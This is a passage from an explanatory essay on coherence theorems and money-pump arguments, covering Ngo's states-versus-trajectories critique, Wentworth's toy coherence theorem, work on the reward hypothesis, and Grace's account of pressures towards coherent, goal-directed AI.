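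This refutes any attempt to derive dangerous AI from the axioms alone. It may not refute Yudkowsky's argument, whose second step is about what optimisation removes. A training process that rewards saving money will discourage the taxi rides even though some utility function ranks them first. But it will equally discourage an agent with coherent preferences that loves riding in taxis. Optimisation removes behaviour that is wasteful by the standards of whoever is optimising, even if the agent's preferences are coherent.

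### Where the taxi ride ends

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, asks what the outcomes in the taxi example are supposed to be. They could be world-states (how the world is at one moment) or whole trajectories.

Ngo's traveller starts in San Francisco (F) and pays $50 a leg to go to San Jose (J), then Berkeley (B), then back to San Francisco. Suppose it cares only about which city it is in and how much money it has. Let u be the value in dollars that it places on being in each city. If each ride is worth the fare,

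u(J) − u(F) > 50
u(B) − u(J) > 50
u(F) − u(B) > 50

Adding these up gives 0 > 150, so no such values exist. If the agent could have stayed where it was, its choices are incoherent.

If the outcomes are trajectories, a round trip is a single outcome rather than a series of trades to add up. The agent may prefer "start in F, visit J and B, and return to F with $150 less" to "stay in F and keep the money", as many people do. Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump.

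Ngo infers that Yudkowsky must have states in mind, since he offers the loop as an example of incoherence. But no theorem requires an agent to care about states instead of trajectories, and some ordinary goals can't be satisfied by any single state. One is to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at the end might not show whether someone read it in year 412, and any records might be forged. Another is to play a great song from start to finish. A pianist with this goal would not be content to play the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest. Ngo thinks that people who care about keeping rules or acting virtuously are also better described as caring about trajectories.

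One might reply that physical laws are reversible, so a complete description of the present would determine the past, including who read the book. Ngo answers that preferences over states would then have all the same problems as preferences over trajectories. If every state contains its own history, being in San Francisco after a tour and being there after staying put are different states, and the traveller can prefer the first.

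Even without such a complete record, the traveller does not return to the state it left. It is older, has new memories and may be sunburnt, and the sun has moved. Ngo calls this last state F′, so the three rides take the traveller from F to J to B to F′, which is not a cycle. Sometimes the difference matters a great deal, since an agent might sensibly visit a city it expects to dislike, learn something there and come back. At other times we ignore it. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we say they changed their mind, even though they now also remember refusing. The axioms do not require an agent to ignore such differences.

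The Upfront Money Pump would avoid the return journey, but the traveller could still prefer a trajectory where it pays to stay over one where it stays for free. The freedom to care about trajectories is therefore a more serious problem for money-pump arguments than the traveller's memories or sunburn.

Ngo concludes that Yudkowsky's claim has content only if we classify outcomes by features that people consider important, and leave out features that extend over time. He thinks the coherence theorems then no longer apply, and he would talk about goal-directedness instead. He later added a note saying that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, but still stood by the broad argument. His conclusion that the theorems no longer apply seems too quick, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem works for any set of outcomes, coarse or fine. If an AI's preferences over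 coarse outcomes meet the axioms, it has a utility function over those outcomes. But the theorem gives no reason to expect an AI to care about coarse outcomes and ignore the differences within them.

### Grouping trajectories

One answer is to keep trajectories but put two of them in the same group unless the difference would matter to some optimising process, such as a person, a company, a training algorithm or natural selection, and then to assign utility to the groups.

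Suppose coin tosses make the robot twitch left, left, right. Nobody who builds it, trains it or competes with it minds whether it does that or twitches right, left, left. The two sequences therefore belong to the same group, and any utility function over groups gives them the same utility. If twitching uses electricity and people care about electricity, twitching may be worse than lying still under any utility function in which having more electricity is better and nothing else about the robot's behaviour matters.

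This grouping still allows the thousand-year book, because authors care about being read. It also allows the taxi tour, because some people enjoy tours and a company might build an agent to arrange them. That seems right, but it means the grouping alone doesn't show that the traveller made a mistake.

It also matters whether the AI counts as one of the optimising processes. If it does, and it cares about its exact sequence of twitches, that alone splits the group, and Shah's construction applies again. If it doesn't, we are assuming that it will care only about differences that its makers or rivals also notice. This may well be true of systems that people train for useful work, but it is a prediction about training and doesn't follow from the axioms. Broome's rule raised a similar difficulty, because applying it required first judging which differences were worth caring about.

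### Values over a final state

John Wentworth takes a different approach in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). In his model, an agent moves from state to state for a fixed number of steps. Nothing is random, and only the final state has any value. Write v(s) for the value of ending in state s, and V_t(s) for the best value the agent can still reach from s at time t. At the last step, V equals v. Before that,

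V_t(s) = the largest V_{t+1}(s′) among the states s′ that the agent can move to from s

An agent acts optimally if it always moves to a state with the highest remaining V.

Suppose the states are the three cities, the agent can travel between any two of them at every step, and its rule is always to stay where it is. If it starts in San Francisco, it ends there, although it could have ended in San Jose or Berkeley. The rule can therefore be optimal only if neither of those cities is better to end in than San Francisco. The same argument applies if the agent starts in San Jose or Berkeley, so all three cities must have the same value, and an agent that cared where it ended up would not follow this rule.

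The general proof uses the same idea. If the agent ends in x when it could have reached y, and from some other starting point ends in y when it could have reached x, then v(x) = v(y). If a chain of such pairs connects all the final states, the agent's behaviour is optimal only if they are all equally good. Wentworth proves that in every other case, the behaviour is optimal for some values that are not all equal.

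We can apply this to the taxi loop by including money in the state. The traveller ends in San Francisco with nothing when it could have ended there with $150, so its behaviour is not optimal if more money is better. Ordinary taxi fares are enough to cause this loss, even if nobody is trying to exploit the traveller. Wentworth takes this to answer the objection that nobody will actually run a money pump on an AI.

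Wentworth stresses that the result depends on the model giving no reward before the last step. If the model allowed rewards at every step, we could make any behaviour optimal by rewarding it enough to outweigh everything later. He compares this to an electric field, which we can give any form by arranging charges suitably, but which has to obey strict rules in empty space. Similarly, coherence restricts what an agent does now for the sake of something it cares about much later.

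A commenter on the toy theorem objects that it assumes most of what it is meant to prove, because it assigns values to final outcomes and supposes that the agent tries to maximise them. Coherence theorems usually start from preferences and derive the values. Wentworth replies to doubts of this kind that if an AI makes and carries out long-term plans that strongly affect distant parts of the world, it must be approximately maximising a utility function over those parts. His proof covers only a world without uncertainty, and he notes that it fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in. The result is useful if it holds more generally, because long-term planning is what worries many people about advanced AI.

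Even if the outcome is the final state, we still have to decide how finely to describe that state. If it includes the agent's memory of its entire journey, only one route leads to each final state, so the agent can never reveal conflicting preferences between two of them. Any rule for travelling is then optimal for some set of unequal values, such as one that assigns higher values to final states whose remembered journeys departed from the rule less often. The theorem can rule something out only if at least some journeys leave no trace that the agent cares about.

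### When a reward can ignore the past

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by giving it a number, called a reward, after each step and adjusting the AI to maximise the expected total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal can be represented as maximising such a total, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. The hypothesis is true only if preferences over whole trajectories can be expressed as rewards for single steps. Two papers work out when this is possible.

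Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start from the usual four axioms, applied to lotteries over trajectories. The axioms guarantee a utility for each trajectory, but the utilities of different trajectories need not be related, so an agent may have to consider its whole past to decide what to do next. The paper then adds stronger conditions one at a time.

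The weakest is memorylessness. Write τ·L for trajectory τ followed by lottery L. For any τ that leads to the point where L and M begin,

τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M

This means that the past makes no difference to how the agent ranks possible futures from the same state. The utility of a step t followed by a trajectory τ then has the form

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ)

where r(t) is a reward for the step and m(t) is a positive number that multiplies the value of everything after it. A condition called additivity makes every multiplier 1, so that utility is a plain sum of rewards. The strongest condition, path-obliviousness, makes utility depend only on where a trajectory starts and ends:

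u(τ) = φ(end) − φ(start)

Here φ assigns a number to each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that chess and freestyle swimming fit this case because only the result counts, whereas judges in diving and figure skating score the whole performance.

We can apply each condition to the taxi loop, with money as part of the state and more of it better than less.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Form of the utility function | Can paying for the loop be the best choice? |
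|---|---|---|
| None | A separate number for each trajectory | Yes |
| Memorylessness | A reward and a multiplier for each step | Yes |
| Additivity | A sum of rewards | Yes, if the rides are worth more than the fares |
| Path-obliviousness | A difference between two states | No |

So even a reward that ignores the past doesn't rule out the loop. If the agent values each ride at $60, paying $150 for three rides is a good deal. Only path-obliviousness makes the journey itself worthless, because it requires the agent to be indifferent between any two routes with the same start and end. Anyone who uses the loop to show that an AI is incoherent assumes something close to that condition.

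Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reach a similar result with a single extra axiom. They first point out that the usual four axioms already provide a reward of a kind. If h is the history so far and t is the next step, we can define

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

This is the amount by which the step increases utility, but computing it may require remembering the entire history. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, they require that adding the same step t before two possible futures changes the strength of the agent's preference between them only by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. If γ(t) is 1, the agent must be indifferent between these two coin tosses:

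- heads gives t and then future 1, and tails gives future 2 alone
- heads gives t and then future 2, and tails gives future 1 alone

Each toss gives an even chance of each future and an even chance of going through t first, so the agent doesn't mind which future follows t. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five axioms if and only if they can be represented by a reward and a multiplier for each step, neither of which depends on earlier steps.

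Wanting two choices to differ violates the fifth axiom. Suppose a diner wants Tuesday's dinner to differ from Monday's. Rice on Tuesday would need a higher reward than pasta if she ate pasta on Monday, but a lower one if she ate rice. Fixed rewards for Tuesday's dishes cannot meet both conditions. The problem disappears if Monday's dinner is part of what she observes on Tuesday, because "rice after pasta" and "rice after rice" can then have different rewards.

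The goal of having someone read a book every year for a thousand years also fails memorylessness. After a year without readers the goal has failed, so the book's author no longer cares whether anyone reads it the next year. Memorylessness would require her to care just as she did before. But the goal can meet the axiom of Bowling and colleagues, which allows a multiplier of 0. Suppose a reader in the thousandth year earns a reward of 1, nothing else earns anything, and any year without a reader has a multiplier of 0, which wipes out all later rewards. The total is then 1 if somebody reads the book every year and 0 otherwise. So a goal that no single state can satisfy may still have a reward that needs no memory, provided that each step shows which year it is and whether anyone read the book.

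An AI's designers can therefore often express a goal about trajectories by adding information to the state, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also recommend. Each addition makes the theory apply to more goals but also adds another way for two visits to San Francisco to differ for the agent.

### A pressure towards coherence

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace describes one such connection. She agrees that any behaviour could be coherent in principle, but points out that coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others. An argument can help predict what AI will do without ruling anything out.

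She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. Suppose an AI assistant signs its user up for a $5-a-week gym membership, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to save money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison, both the assistant and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses. A competing assistant without this fault may also replace it.

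Shah's construction doesn't remove any of these pressures, because it only gives a description that fits the behaviour from outside. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second to leave eventually.

Grace guesses that an agent that becomes more coherent will usually end up with preferences close to those it started with. If it has been inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve, and is much less likely to come to value one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and pursue its aims more effectively, much as a company does better if it stops switching between chief executives with opposite plans. If this guess is right, Yudkowsky's traveller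 would be more likely to stop taking taxis than to start wanting to go in circles.

The argument depends on the agent having preferences that are more than a summary of its behaviour, and Grace admits that it isn't clear what would count as such a preference. She suggests looking for something inside the agent that tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. To find that tendency, we would have to observe or predict what the agent does in those circumstances, so we would still be relying on behaviour. This is less of a problem than it was for Shah's robot, because behaviour across many situations is better evidence than one sequence of twitches. Someone could still explain it all by an elaborate taste for particular histories, but that explanation would become less and less believable.

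AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also written mainly by Grace, lists what must be true for this pressure to make an agent change itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its preferences, and the likely losses must be large enough to be worth the trouble. It must also treat the loss as a reason to change. An agent with cyclic preferences approved of every trade that led to the loss, so it might conclude that the loss was fine. The pressure may often be too weak to matter. Grace notes that humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, though she adds that computers have sometimes done quickly what took humans that long.

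The pressure to be coherent also isn't equally strong for every axiom. Cyclic preferences can cost an agent money even if it has foresight, but an agent with preferential gaps can protect itself by following Thornley's policy of never taking anything worse than what it has refused. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, a recent essay on the dispute over coherence theorems, complains that Thornley struggled to give concrete examples of such an agent. The coin-collecting agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between long and short games are at least a simple example. An agent like this incurs no losses, by its own standards, that would prompt it or anyone who shares its preferences to fill the gaps.
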